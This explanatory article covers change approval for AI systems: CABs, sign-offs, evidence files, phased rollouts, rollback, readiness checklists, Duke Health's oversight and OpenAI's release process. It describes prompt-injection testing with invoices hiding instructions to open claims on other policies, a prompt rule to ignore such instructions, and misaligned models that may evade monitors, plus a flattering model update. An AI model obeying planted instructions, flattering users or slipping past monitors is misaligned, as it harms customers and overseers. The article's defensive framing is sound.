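# Change advisory boards, phased rollouts and rollback plans for AI systems: how sign-off chains work and where they fail

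## What a change advisory board is and why AI systems strain it

A shop that sells kitchen appliances has an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions using a language model rented from an AI company. The team that looks after the assistant wants to switch to a newer model that is cheaper and better at long conversations. Someone at the shop has to approve the switch before it goes live.

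In many organisations, a change advisory board (CAB) assesses proposed changes and either gives final approval or advises the manager who does. Its members come from several functions, such as operations, security, legal and customer service.

In ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running IT services, a change is any addition, alteration or removal that could affect a running system. *ITIL glossary and abbreviations* (Hanna and Rance, 2011) includes changes to processes, tools, metrics and documentation. For an AI system, changes also include those made to the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output), the prompt (standing instructions in plain language that accompany every conversation), the tools the model can operate, the data it draws on, the thresholds at which it hands a case to a person, and the filters that block unsafe answers.

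Other people will usually have reviewed the model swap before it reaches the shop's CAB. The security team may have checked where customers' data goes, and a lawyer may have read the supplier's terms. Each of them gives a sign-off, which is a recorded statement by a named person or team that the change meets the requirements they are responsible for. A sign-off chain is the ordered set of sign-offs a change needs before release.

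After approval, a new model usually reaches customers in stages. In a phased rollout, the organization releases the change to a growing share of users, uses or permissions, and someone decides between stages whether to continue. The idea is old in IT. CERN's *Glossary*, which preserves an earlier version of ITIL's wording, defines a "pilot" as a limited deployment that reduces risk and gathers users' reactions. If the new model does badly, the organization can attempt a rollback, returning the system to an earlier working version. ITIL calls this "back-out", and Hanna and Rance tie it to a baseline, a snapshot of the system that serves as a reference point. Someone must therefore take the snapshot before the change goes in.

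### Three types of change

No board could examine everything that happens to a large computer system, so ITIL sorts changes by how much scrutiny they need.

A standard change is a type of change that has been approved in advance. It is low-risk, fairly common and follows a written procedure. Hanna and Rance give the example of a password reset. Atlassian, which sells software for managing changes, adds the example of replacing a failing router with an identical one in its guide *What is IT change management*. Once someone has assessed the risk of that swap, nobody needs to reassess it each time a router fails.

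A normal change is neither pre-approved nor urgent, so people assess it case by case. Atlassian's examples range from moving to a new data centre, a high-risk change that may need a CAB, to a small website change that a colleague or an automated check can clear quickly.

An emergency change has to go in as soon as possible to stop or prevent serious harm. The usual example is a patch for a security hole. Hanna and Rance describe an emergency CAB, a subgroup of the full board, for these changes. The organisation may wait until it calls the meeting to choose the members. To save time, staff following Metro State's *Change Enablement*, a university's version of the ITIL process, write the documentation and carry out the full review after the change is in.

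For the appliance shop, the model swap is a normal change. Switching off the assistant's ability to issue refunds, an hour after it starts refunding the wrong people, is an emergency change. Adding a new branch's opening hours to the assistant's data looks like a standard change. Rewording a sentence of the prompt is harder to classify. It is as common and quick as a password reset, but the type of change depends on the risk, which is hard to judge in advance for a reworded sentence.

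### Change boards before and after ITIL

Engineers used change boards long before ITIL. NASA ran one for the Apollo spacecraft. In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, Low counts 90 meetings between June 1967 and July 1969, at which the board considered 1,697 changes, or about 19 a meeting. It approved 1,341 and rejected 356, roughly one in five. Low thought this share was small and explained that NASA reviewed proposals before they reached the board and sent up only those it judged mandatory for flight safety. The board examined a small piece of plastic for the inside of the astronauts' ballpoint pen in as much technical detail as a new spacecraft hatch. It assumed that every change was undesirable, because a change voids all earlier test and flight experience and may have effects well beyond those in the first engineering analysis.

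Software changes went through the same process. Panels below the board considered all computer programs, and the board itself handled software changes that could affect schedules or missions. The online archive ibiblio has a June 1969 memo on the 31st meeting of an Apollo Software Configuration Control Board, as well as individual change requests. One request, dated two days after the first moon landing, proposed to stop radar hardware from taking memory cycles away from the lunar module's computer.

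In commercial computing, the practice traces back to IBM, where Edward van Schaik and colleagues developed a management method for mainframe computers in 1979. Van Haren Publishing says that the British government office responsible for ITIL used that method as a reference. The ITIL volume on the subject, *Change Management* (1989), was a 54-page book from CCTA, the government's computing agency.

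A year later Clarke (1990), in *Exploiting the Application Software Portfolio Through Change Control and Configuration Management*, set out how such a body should work from week to week. Clarke's panel had members from the user groups, the designers, the programmers, the testers and computer operations. They commented in writing on requests as they circulated, and met about once a fortnight to decide on those with complete paperwork. Paperwork was complete only when, for every controlled document from the program specification to the user manual, one member had drafted the necessary changes, another had taken primary responsibility for checking the draft, and every member had signed. Clarke also wanted approved changes bundled into packages, partly because testing cost too much to repeat for each change and some changes depended on others.

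This way of working suits an organisation that releases new software a few times a year. Many organisations now release far more often, and ITIL's publishers have adjusted. ITIL 4, which began to appear in February 2019, first called the practice "change control". By October, its publisher Axelos was renaming it "change enablement" (Anand, 2019). Readers had taken "control" to mean control over changes or teams, but Axelos had meant control over the rate of changes.

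The new name came with a different view of who should approve changes. ITIL 4 gives approval to a "change authority", the person or group that authorises a particular kind of change. This can be a CAB, a manager, a colleague of the author or, for some changes, an automated check. AWS's *What is ITIL?* describes this as a recognition of automation and decentralised authority. Good e-Learning's *ITIL 4 vs ITIL (Version 5)* dates the launch of the next edition, ITIL (Version 5), to February 2026. Change enablement keeps its name in that edition, and ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Changes Explained* lists AI governance among the new publications' subjects.

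### Boards that advise and boards that decide

The "A" in CAB stands for "advisory", but many boards decide whether changes go ahead. ITIL's definition of the board has changed over time. In the older text at CERN, the board advises a change manager on assessing, prioritising and scheduling changes. The 2011 text from Hanna and Rance omits the change manager and adds "authorization" to the list of things the board supports, so a reader could fairly conclude that the board approves changes. AXELOS (2023) wrote that the advisory board had often "sadly and wrongly morphed into a Change Approval Board".

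Organisations differ in how much authority they give the CAB. At Metro State, a designated change authority authorises the change, and the CAB may offer expert advice when the impact is high. The University of Houston's *IT Change Management Committee (CMC)* glossary describes a CAB that meets weekly and approves changes of medium to high priority, risk or impact, although it also describes a change manager who authorises all changes. US government security guidance, as reproduced on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3* page, refers to boards that "review and approve" changes. Advisera's *Change Advisory Board in ITIL* notes that ISO/IEC 20000, the international standard for managing IT services, does not mention the CAB, so the standard leaves organisations free to choose their own arrangement.

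Boards differ in who answers for the result of a change. Apollo's board included the directors of the main technical divisions and the contractors' program managers, but the program manager who chaired it made the final decision on every change. One person was therefore responsible if a change went wrong. Clarke instead wanted the panel's approval to make all its members jointly responsible, on the ground that this would improve quality. It may, but members who are jointly responsible for a model swap could each assume that someone else has examined it properly.

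### Lower risk, and a second pair of eyes

Organisations put up with all this mainly to reduce the risk of changes and to satisfy regulatory requirements, according to DORA, a research programme on software delivery.

The second usually comes down to segregation of duties, the rule that someone other than the author of a change must approve it, so that no individual controls a process from end to end. The rule guards against fraud and sabotage as well as error. A programmer at a bank who can both write and release a change to the payments system can also redirect the payments. The Aerospace Corporation's *CM-3(4)* page, which applies the US government's security controls to spacecraft, describes one engineer proposing a patch to the flight software and another official validating its effect on security and approving it before anyone packages it for upload.

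A change can satisfy one of these purposes and fail the other. If a colleague reads the request for the model swap, sees nothing odd and approves it, the organization has segregated its duties and can prove it to an auditor, but it has learned almost nothing about the new model. An automated test that runs the new model on two thousand old customer questions may lower the risk a good deal, but if the person who wants the swap also wrote the test and can release the result, nobody independent has checked anything. Segregation of duties also doesn't require a board. DORA recommends meeting it through peer review, with a colleague's approval recorded in the software the developers already use, and doubts that boards outside the team do much to reduce risk.

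### What is different about an AI system

A reviewer who approves a change is predicting what it will do. Good engineering makes that prediction easier by limiting how far a change can reach. For example, Low writes that only about 100 wires joined the Saturn rocket to the Apollo spacecraft, so one person could understand the whole connection and cope with the effects of a change on either side. Ordinary software has narrow interfaces too, though programmers do not always keep to them. Systems built on language models weaken this containment, which weakens several of the assumptions behind a CAB.

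The most basic difficulty is that reviewers can't tell how the system will behave by reading its code. In an older, rule-based assistant, a programmer could find the line that set the returns period at 30 days. In the shop's new assistant, the request for the model swap may change only one line, the model's name. The assistant's behaviour depends on the model's weights, billions of numbers in which no reviewer can look up the returns policy. If the new model tends to offer upset customers an extra fortnight as a gesture of goodwill, the CAB can't discover that by studying the request. Someone has to test the model by asking it questions, and even then they learn only about the questions they thought to ask.

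A small edit can also shift behaviour everywhere at once, because the prompt accompanies every conversation the assistant has. Apollo's engineers already assumed that a simple change might have distant effects, but AI systems have this problem to a much larger degree. For example, the team adds the words "keep answers short" because customers complain about long replies on delivery times. Delivery replies get shorter, but the answer on how to clean a deep fryer also loses its opening warning to unplug the fryer and let the oil cool.

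Changes that are good separately can interact badly. Say the shop's CAB approves a prompt edit in March that tells the assistant to settle complaints itself where it can, which saves staff time. In April it approves a tool that lets the assistant refund up to £50, which customers like. Both changes pass their tests, but with both in place the assistant settles complaints by giving customers £50. Clarke knew in 1990 that change requests could depend on one another, and bundled them for that reason. Clarke's panel could hope to find a dependency in the specifications, but here neither request mentions the other, and a board that reviews requests one at a time has no particular reason to compare them.

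The supplier may also update the model without being asked. If the appliance shop's software refers to the model by a general name, and the supplier points that name at a newer version overnight, customers the next morning will be using an assistant that nobody at the shop has approved. The shop made no change of its own, so the board has no request to consider. ITIL's definition of a CAB allows suppliers to be members, which makes sense for a firm that installs a company's servers, but an AI company with many thousands of customers will not send someone to the shop's meetings. Other online software also updates itself, but users can at least see a new layout in an accounting program, whereas they may not notice a slightly different way of answering questions about gas hobs.

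Finally, an AI system may cause harm by giving bad advice without crashing. Hanna and Rance define an incident as an unplanned interruption to a service or a reduction in its quality, and bad advice is a reduction in quality. Interruptions are much easier to detect, however, and much monitoring is designed to catch them through signs such as unresponsive servers, pages that fail to load and floods of error messages. Suppose that after the model swap a customer asks whether a portable heater can run off an extension lead, and the assistant replies, politely and in under a second, that any lead will do. The software logs a successful conversation, and the customer gives it five stars before following the unsafe advice.

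## From change request to final approval, step by step

The insurer in this example is fictional, as are its staff and figures, but the steps follow published practice. Its website assistant handles 100,000 conversations a day. Customers ask whether their policy covers a leaking roof, how to report a stolen bicycle and when a payment will arrive. The assistant can look up a policy and open a claim, but it can't pay one. The supplier of the underlying model has released a newer version that costs 30% less to run, and will withdraw the old one on 30 June. The team that maintains the assistant wants to switch in March.

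### The request and its risk class

The assistant's product manager starts by filing a change request. *Phase 8*, a practitioner's guide to releasing AI in large companies, lists what the request should contain: the author, the type of change, test results compared with the version in use, a rollback plan, the switch that turns the feature off, and the largest share of users the change can reach at each point. The guide warns that filling this in after the release produces a "fictional audit record".

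The team should also write down what it hopes to gain. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that grew out of workshops with Swedish companies and public agencies. Teams following it state the intended benefit, an early way to measure it and the limits they must respect, then set thresholds for moving from one stage of a project to the next. For the insurer, the benefit is a smaller bill and the limit is that wrong answers about cover must not increase. Writing this down in January keeps the team from changing the aim in March, for example to friendlier replies.

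The easiest mistake to make in a change request is to leave something out. Suppose a team replaces a model and also rewords the prompt, because the new model follows instructions more literally than the old one. If the request mentions only the model, the reviewers won't assess the new prompt. The request should therefore give the exact version of the model, the prompt, the tools and the documents, including those that stay the same. This step produces a numbered change record that every later document refers to.

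A change manager from outside the assistant's team then classifies the request as a normal change, like the appliance shop's model swap, and decides how risky it is. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends that hospitals grade AI tools by the severity and likelihood of potential harm. By that test, the insurer's change is high-risk. A customer wrongly told that the policy covers flood damage may order repairs they can't afford, and an error that affects one conversation in a thousand will happen 100 times a day.

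The class determines who sees the change, so a classification mistake affects every later step. If the manager marks the model swap as low-risk, the privacy team may never hear about it. Joyce and colleagues describe a workgroup at Bryan Health, a US health system, that includes a leader from each reviewing department and decides which proposals need a full review. This gives each department a chance to object to being left out.

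### The upstream sign-offs

The insurer's high-risk changes need sign-offs from model evaluation, security, privacy, legal and the business owner. The reviewers receive the change record and a test copy of the assistant with the new model and prompt.

The evaluation team runs the old and new assistants on 3,000 past conversations, and claims staff mark the answers without knowing which version wrote them. The old assistant gives wrong information about cover in 36 conversations and the new one in 27. At that rate, the new assistant would give about 900 wrong answers a day instead of 1,200. But an average can hide a serious problem. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system whose accuracy rises 1% worldwide but falls 50% in one country, and advises teams to test important subgroups separately. The insurer's evaluators therefore write 600 questions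 about flood damage, where the policy wording is most complicated. The old assistant gets 9 wrong and the new one 33. Floods come up in about 5,000 conversations a day, so the new assistant would give about 275 wrong flood answers daily instead of 75.

These results are of little use if the evaluators test a different system from the one customers will use, for example by trying the new model on the supplier's own website without the insurer's prompt and policy documents.

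The security team attacks the test copy. Customers can upload repair invoices, and an attacker could hide an instruction in one telling the assistant to open a claim on another customer's policy. The team tries 400 such documents and reports how often the assistant followed the hidden instruction and whether the limits on its tools blocked the action. A less thorough review would check only the supplier's security certificate, which covers the supplier's computers but not the insurer's tools.

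Customers describe their illnesses when they claim for a cancelled holiday, so the privacy officer checks where the new model runs, how long the supplier keeps conversations and whether it may train on them. The officer then updates the insurer's data protection assessment, because the new model may run in a different country even though the supplier and the contract are the same.

A lawyer reads a sample of the assistant's replies about cover and complaints, because a customer may later argue that the insurer has to honour them. The lawyer approves the wording and lists the subjects that the assistant must pass to staff. The lawyer should pick the sample, because the assistant's team would probably choose good replies.

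Marta Duarte, the head of claims, signs last as the business owner. Her signature means that she judges the saving to be worth the remaining errors and believes her staff can cope if the assistant goes offline. Joyce and colleagues want hospitals to prepare a substitute workflow for such outages. If Duarte signs before she has seen the other four reports, her signature adds no information, because everyone already knew she wanted the change.

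Joyce and colleagues also recommend having different people deploy a tool and oversee its deployment, where possible. The *Responsible AI Checklist* (2025) from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) similarly gives separate examples for the "reporter" and the "reviewer". At Bryan Health, five groups (clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics) have each written a 12-question assessment, and the central workgroup combines their findings into one risk profile.

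Combining the findings is harder when the change is still being edited. Suppose the insurer's evaluators finish on Monday. On Wednesday the security team asks for a new sentence in the prompt telling the assistant to ignore instructions in uploaded documents, and the team making the change adds it on Thursday. Everyone has now signed, but nobody has evaluated the final prompt, which may make the assistant ignore invoices altogether. Each sign-off should therefore name the version it covers, and the change manager needs the authority to reopen earlier sign-offs.

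### The evidence file

The product manager collects the results in an evidence file. The full reports may run to hundreds of pages, so the file opens with a summary for the board:

| Item | Entry | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Model 4 to model 5; prompt version 61 to version 62; tools and documents unchanged | Product manager |
| Reason | Running cost down 30%; supplier withdraws model 4 on 30 June | Product manager |
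| Risk class | Normal change, high risk | Change manager |
| Answers about cover | 3,000 past conversations: 36 wrong with model 4, 27 with model 5 (prompt 62) | Head of evaluation |
| Weakest subject | 600 flood questions: 9 wrong with model 4, 33 with model 5 (prompt 62) | Head of evaluation |
| Security | 400 documents with hidden instructions: assistant obeyed 3, tool limits blocked all 3 (prompt 62) | Security lead |
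| Privacy | Same country; supplier deletes conversations after 30 days and does not train on them | Privacy officer |
| Legal | Replies about cover and complaints approved (prompt 61) | Company lawyer |
| Release and rollback | Tuesday 9 March, 10:00, in stages; return to model 4 rehearsed on 2 March in 11 minutes | Operations lead |
| Remaining risk | About 900 wrong answers about cover a day | Marta Duarte, head of claims |

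Most of these entries contain a number, a date or a version that somebody can check. The board would learn nothing useful from an entry like "Rollback plan: yes". An accurate summary can still mislead. If the product manager had described the flood result as "a slight decline on some weather-related queries", the board would probably have moved on to the next line.

Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) is a public example of such a file, in draft form, for AI tools in hospitals. The team proposing a tool must recommend whether to proceed, give reasons, and describe what could happen if the tool misses something, raises a false alarm or makes something up. The team must also give criteria for updating or retiring the tool, which the insurer's file lacks.

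### The board meeting

The insurer's board meets on Thursday 4 March. In *Phase 8*, a typical board has a senior engineer from the company's AI platform, another from the team making the change, and, where relevant, a risk specialist and someone who represents customers. According to *Phase 8*, most reviews should take five to ten minutes, because the members don't repeat the technical review. In its worked example, a board spends eight minutes on a prompt change for a customer-support assistant with 4 million users.

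The guide argues that a board that re-examines technical decisions duplicates earlier work and loses the engineers' trust. Apollo's board, which examined the plastic in a ballpoint pen, took the opposite view of its job. The guide's advice seems right as a general rule, since a board can't evaluate a language model in ten minutes. But board members are often the first people to see all the reports together, so they should feel free to ask a technical question when two reports are inconsistent.

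The board first checks that the file is complete. In this case, the lawyer approved replies written with version 61 of the prompt, while everyone else reviewed version 62. The lawyer could not have noticed, because version 61 was the latest version at the time. The board asks for a second look at the replies before release.

Then they look for conflicts with other changes. The five reviewers examined only the model swap, but the board has the calendar for the whole company. On 10 March, a day after the planned release, the home insurance team will put new policy wording into the assistant's documents. If wrong answers rise that week, nobody will know which change caused it. Another problem is that the evaluators tested the new model with the old wording.

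*Phase 8* suggests releasing on Tuesdays, Wednesdays or Thursdays between 10:00 and 16:00, when enough people are around to deal with problems, and avoiding busy periods such as the end of a financial quarter. An insurer should also check the weather forecast, because a storm would bring a rush of flood questions, which the new model answers worst.

The rollback plan looks good because the operations lead has tried it. One member asks whether it will still work in July. It won't, because the supplier will have withdrawn model 4 by then. The board accepts the plan for a March release but records the date it expires.

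Finally, the board needs the name of the person who accepts the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after the safeguards. "Claims department" isn't enough, because a department can't accept a risk or explain the decision afterwards. Joyce and colleagues found that hospitals often lack clear accountability for individual AI tools, and they advise hospitals to reassign it when people change jobs. Duarte states plainly in her entry that she accepts about 900 wrong answers a day, compared with about 1,200 from the present assistant.

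### The decision

The board can approve the change, approve it with conditions, defer it or reject it. Deferral suits a change that may be fine but has an incomplete file. Rejection means the change isn't worth its risk as proposed, so the team needs a different proposal.

The insurer's board approves the swap with conditions. It moves the release to 16 March, when the new policy wording will have been in use for a while, and asks the evaluators to repeat their tests with that wording. The old model will keep answering flood questions until the new one does at least as well on them. This should reduce wrong answers to about 700 a day, which Duarte accepts. Since the old model becomes unavailable on 30 June, the product manager has to report on the flood questions by 31 May.

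Conditions can create new problems. The insurer will now be running two models, with software that decides which questions are about floods, and nobody has reviewed that arrangement. A customer who writes "water came up through the kitchen floor" may be describing a flood without using the word, and might get the wrong model. The evaluators must also test the sorting before 16 March. Someone also has to make sure the condition takes effect, ideally by setting up the release software to block the rollout until the condition is in place.

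Some organisations could let test results determine the decision. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI that keeps learning after release, proposes four outcomes: approval, conditional approval, clinical review and rejection. The system compares each new version of a model with a minimum performance level and a fixed earlier result. In a test on a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, the sixth version received conditional approval because data from different sites had diverged. The seventh went to clinical review because its performance had fallen below the earlier result.

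Fixed thresholds make it harder for a board to lower its standards when a deadline is close, but they only cover what someone chose to measure. A threshold on wrong answers would not have caught the new policy wording due a day after the release.

### The release window and the review afterwards

The board's approval applies to the versions in the file and to a release window, in this case 10:00 to 16:00 on 16 March. The release manager checks that the conditions have been met, confirms who is on call and starts the first stage, which covers a small share of customers. The main danger at this point is an extra change. An engineer who has been waiting to fix a typo in the prompt may add the fix because a release is going out anyway, and customers then get version 63 instead of the version the board approved.

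After the rollout, the change manager and Duarte compare the wrong answers, complaints and supplier's bill with the evidence file. They then close the change record or reopen the case. They should add any new kinds of error to the evaluators' test questions.

In *Phase 8*'s example, the review takes ten minutes on the morning after the change reaches all users. That is late enough to find a fault in the software but too soon for an insurer, because a customer who receives bad advice about flood cover in March may not find out until a claim fails in May. The insurer therefore needs a second review a few months later, in which claims staff look for disputes that began with something the assistant said.

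They will find those disputes more easily if staff can mark them when they arise. Joyce and colleagues describe an AI flag that Duke Health, a health system in North Carolina, added to its ordinary form for reporting patient safety events, so staff don't have to learn a second reporting system. A clinical AI specialist and the tool's clinical and technical owners then join the investigation of each flagged event.

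### Readiness checklists

Much of an evidence file comes from readiness checklists, which set out what a team must do before releasing a system. An influential early one for machine learning is *The ML Test Score*, which Breck and colleagues wrote at Google in 2017. Its 28 tests are split equally between data, model development, infrastructure and monitoring. Some are technical, such as checking that the system computes its inputs the same way in training and in use. Others would suit any assistant, such as trying the new model on a small share of traffic first, making sure the team can restore the old one quickly, and practising that rollback when there is no emergency.

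A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point if the test runs automatically and repeatedly. It adds up the points in each group, and its final score is the lowest of the four totals. A team with seven points for data, seven for model development, seven for infrastructure and one for monitoring therefore scores one, which on Breck and colleagues' scale means there may be "serious holes in reliability". An average would have hidden the weak monitoring. Breck and colleagues acknowledge that, under this rule, someone can do a lot of useful work on the stronger groups without raising the score.

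Breck and colleagues used the checklist to interview 36 Google teams. No single test was in use at more than 80% of the teams, although for most tests at least half the teams had done some of the work. One team found that a thousand-line file of code preparing its model's inputs was untested. Another realised that it could not tell whether its worldwide service was giving poor results in a single country. A team working on speech said its system could not be biased because it only received "vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked how well it worked for speakers of African American English, the team agreed, after a long pause, that it had more to do.

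That last exchange probably depended on having an interviewer, because on a form the speech team could have written "considered, not applicable" and moved on. The study also recorded what teams had in place, but not whether those with higher scores had fewer failures, so it can't show that the checklist made systems more reliable. *It Comes in Notebooks* (2026), a study of how practitioners turn prototypes into working systems, points out that the checklist prescribes what a mature system should do but doesn't describe the decisions practitioners actually make.

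The insurer could not use all 28 tests. Breck and colleagues meant them for systems that a company trains itself and updates constantly, such as ones that predict ad clicks. An insurer that rents a model can't inspect the training data, so it depends more on its own tests of the finished assistant.

The Australian government's AI technical standard, a current example that also covers bought systems, separates what agencies must do from what they should do. Under *Statement 35*, agencies must release AI systems in phases. They must also verify that the whole system is ready, including code, model and data, and follow change management practices. According to the standard, change management typically involves an impact assessment, approvals, testing and a record of why the agency is making the change. It also typically involves understanding what happens if a model updates itself, and whether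 the agency can switch those updates off. Agencies should also limit interruptions to the service, but this is not mandatory.

*Statement 36*, on rollback, recommends, but does not require, that agencies have a rollout and rollback strategy, shift traffic gradually between versions, check that a system is healthy before sending users to it, and be able to return to the last stable version. It also recommends that the return be automatic for critical failures the agency has defined beforehand, and that people decide how to handle other failures.

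An agency could therefore meet every "must" in these two statements without having a tested way to return to the previous version. This matters less during the rollout, because an agency that splits traffic between two versions still has the old one running. It becomes a real problem once the new version has reached everyone and the agency switches the old one off. An insurer borrowing from the standard would do well to treat the rollback items as compulsory.

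### What happened when surgeons adopted a checklist

There is little direct evidence on whether checklists make AI releases safer, but surgeons have studied theirs on a large scale. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre.

Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities around the world and reported the results in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*. They compared 3,733 patients before the change with 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. *Surgical checklists* describes these results as reductions of 47% and 36%, which are very large for a paper checklist. However, the study had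 no comparison group of hospitals without the checklist, and staff knew that researchers were observing them, which may have made them more careful in general.

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) examined the province-wide adoption of these checklists, using records from 101 hospitals to compare the three months before each hospital introduced its checklist with the three months after. According to *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review of 13 studies, this was the largest, with 109,341 patients before and 106,360 after. Deaths fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither difference was statistically significant, though the result for deaths is compatible with anything from no benefit to a reduction of about a fifth.

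The two studies may disagree because Ontario's teams did not really use the checklist. Ontario's hospitals self-reported using it in nearly all operations, and the province had required them to publish the figures. Leape (2014) argued in an editorial, *The Checklist Conundrum*, that failure to really use the checklist was the likely explanation, because ticking the boxes doesn't help patients unless the team does what they describe. Haynes's hospitals had volunteered and had help with training, so their staff had more reason to take the checklist seriously.

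Leape may be right, but if compulsory checklists tend to become paperwork, Ontario's results are the better guide to what an organisation will achieve by imposing one. Ontario's patients also had a lower death rate to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

Other studies don't settle the matter. One review of 25 studies states its conclusion in its title, *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist*. One of those studies, by Tillman and colleagues (2013), followed 6,935 US patients. Infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but there was no significant change in six other specialties or in deaths. With that many comparisons, one good result could be luck. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist and related postoperative outcomes*, a survey of 172 health facilities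 in Ethiopia, found that checklist use was associated with fewer deaths. But well-run facilities may be more likely both to use a checklist and to keep their patients alive.

The dispute gives the insurer a reason to write checklist items that are hard to complete without doing the work. An operations lead can tick "rollback tested" without a rehearsal, but would have to run one, or deliberately lie, to enter the date and the 11 minutes. The board can also ask for the evidence behind one item at each meeting, such as the rehearsal log or ten of the marked conversations.

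### Staged approval at Duke Health

At Duke Health, AI and other algorithms that help clinicians make decisions go through a series of approvals over the life of each tool. Duke calls this process Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. The committee in charge has two co-chairs, one from the medical school and one from the health system. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists the other members, who include leaders from nursing and innovation and the chairs of subcommittees on regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring.

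*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) describes four phases for introducing an AI tool. During model development, the team tests the tool on past patients' records. In silent evaluation, the tool runs on current patients' data, but clinicians don't see its alerts, so the team can check its predictions without affecting care. In effectiveness evaluation, the team gives the tool to a small group of users and compares it with the existing way of working. In general deployment, the tool becomes part of normal care at a larger scale, with regular monitoring in case its performance declines.

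Teams have to submit evidence at checkpoints. For a vendor's tool, Duke Health's *Impact Potential Checkpoint* (2024) calls for the vendor's description of the model and, where relevant, proof of clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration. If the hospital wants to set its own threshold for an alert, the team has to justify it. On the readiness form, the team then provides results from a small, representative group of patients, training materials and screenshots of what clinicians will see. The team also reports any changes to the tool's inputs, interface and thresholds, and to the decisions it supports. Duke Health's later *Sustained Impact Checkpoint* (2024) requires a report on how the tool has performed in use and whether people have adopted it.

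The insurer does nearly all its review before one meeting. Duke's committee can approve a silent trial without approving the tool for patients, so it doesn't have to predict everything from tests on old records. This matters because published research often stops at such tests. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of ways to reduce bias in healthcare algorithms, all published before December 2022. Most reported success, but none had evaluated its method in a real clinical setting, so all 35 belong to the first of Duke's four phases.

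An insurer could copy the silent phase at low cost. For a week, both models would answer the same customer questions, but customers would see only the old model's answers. The evaluators would then compare the two sets of answers. This comparison would cover current questions, including any about a storm that happened after the evaluators chose the 3,000 past conversations.

The process takes a lot of expert time. *AEGIS* contrasts the periodic human reviews in Duke's monitoring with its own continuous, automatic checks, which can respond sooner when data changes. The paper is promoting its own system, but a committee that meets periodically will be slower to notice a sudden fault. The committee can, however, consider whether nurses find an alert useful, which is harder to automate.

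*A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022) reports that Duke began adding models to the process in January 2021 and was managing 52 by the time of the paper. Wicklund later reported in HealthLeaders that more than 80 AI tools were in use across the health system, though that may include tools outside the committee's remit. Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos, who directs the programme, says in Duke University's *Duke's Human Approach to AI in Health Care* that a tool does not move forward if its benefits are unclear or its risks outweigh them. Neither count includes the tools that Duke turned down, so we can't use them to work out how often Duke rejects a tool.

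## Who approves a release inside AI companies

An insurer that rents a model can test it and refuse to use it, but has no say in whether the supplier releases it. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their time, make that decision themselves under rules they wrote. Their process is much like an ordinary sign-off chain, in which specialists write reports, a group reviews them and somebody accepts the residual risk. But a mistake could do more harm, mostly to people outside the company.

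### The release path at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles the risk of severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research.

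OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each category of risk. A model reaches High if it makes an existing route to severe harm significantly easier, for example by helping someone with basic technical training create a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical if it opens a new kind of route, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without human help. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

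Only some changes take this path. They include every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, agents that substantially extend what AI can do (even if only staff use them), and major changes to how people can use an existing model, such as letting customers train it further. Smaller updates qualify only if they cause an unexpected jump in capabilities. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), made up of OpenAI leaders from several functions, decides unclear cases. As with the insurer's risk classes, a change wrongly treated as minor may never reach the reviewers. The focus on severe harm also leaves out many ordinary faults, such as the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model.

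For a change that qualifies, OpenAI first runs automated tests. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The testers try to get as much out of the model as a determined attacker could, so they use a version that rarely refuses requests and give it the best supporting software available. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release.

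The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. The group considers the test scores but makes its own judgement. It can decide that the model has crossed a threshold, that it hasn't, or that it needs a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by outside experts to misuse the model.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also needs a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways the release could lead to severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguards work, the remaining risk and any weaknesses in the information. OpenAI considers malicious users separately from misaligned models, which might cause harm on their own initiative. For malicious users, it might argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitors will catch misuse in time, or that only trusted customers have access, and it needs separate evidence for each argument.

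OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards. That saves work, but a monitor that worked well on last year's model may miss some of what a more capable model does.

The SAG then makes one of three findings:

- It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and recommends release.
- It wants further evaluation of the safeguards.
- It finds the safeguards inadequate, and recommends stronger ones or different release conditions.

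The list doesn't include a plain rejection. The insurer's board could ask a team for a different proposal, but the SAG is supposed to suggest what would make the release acceptable, and to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as it can while still reducing the risk. The SAG also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. If a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change and stays more protective than the competitor.

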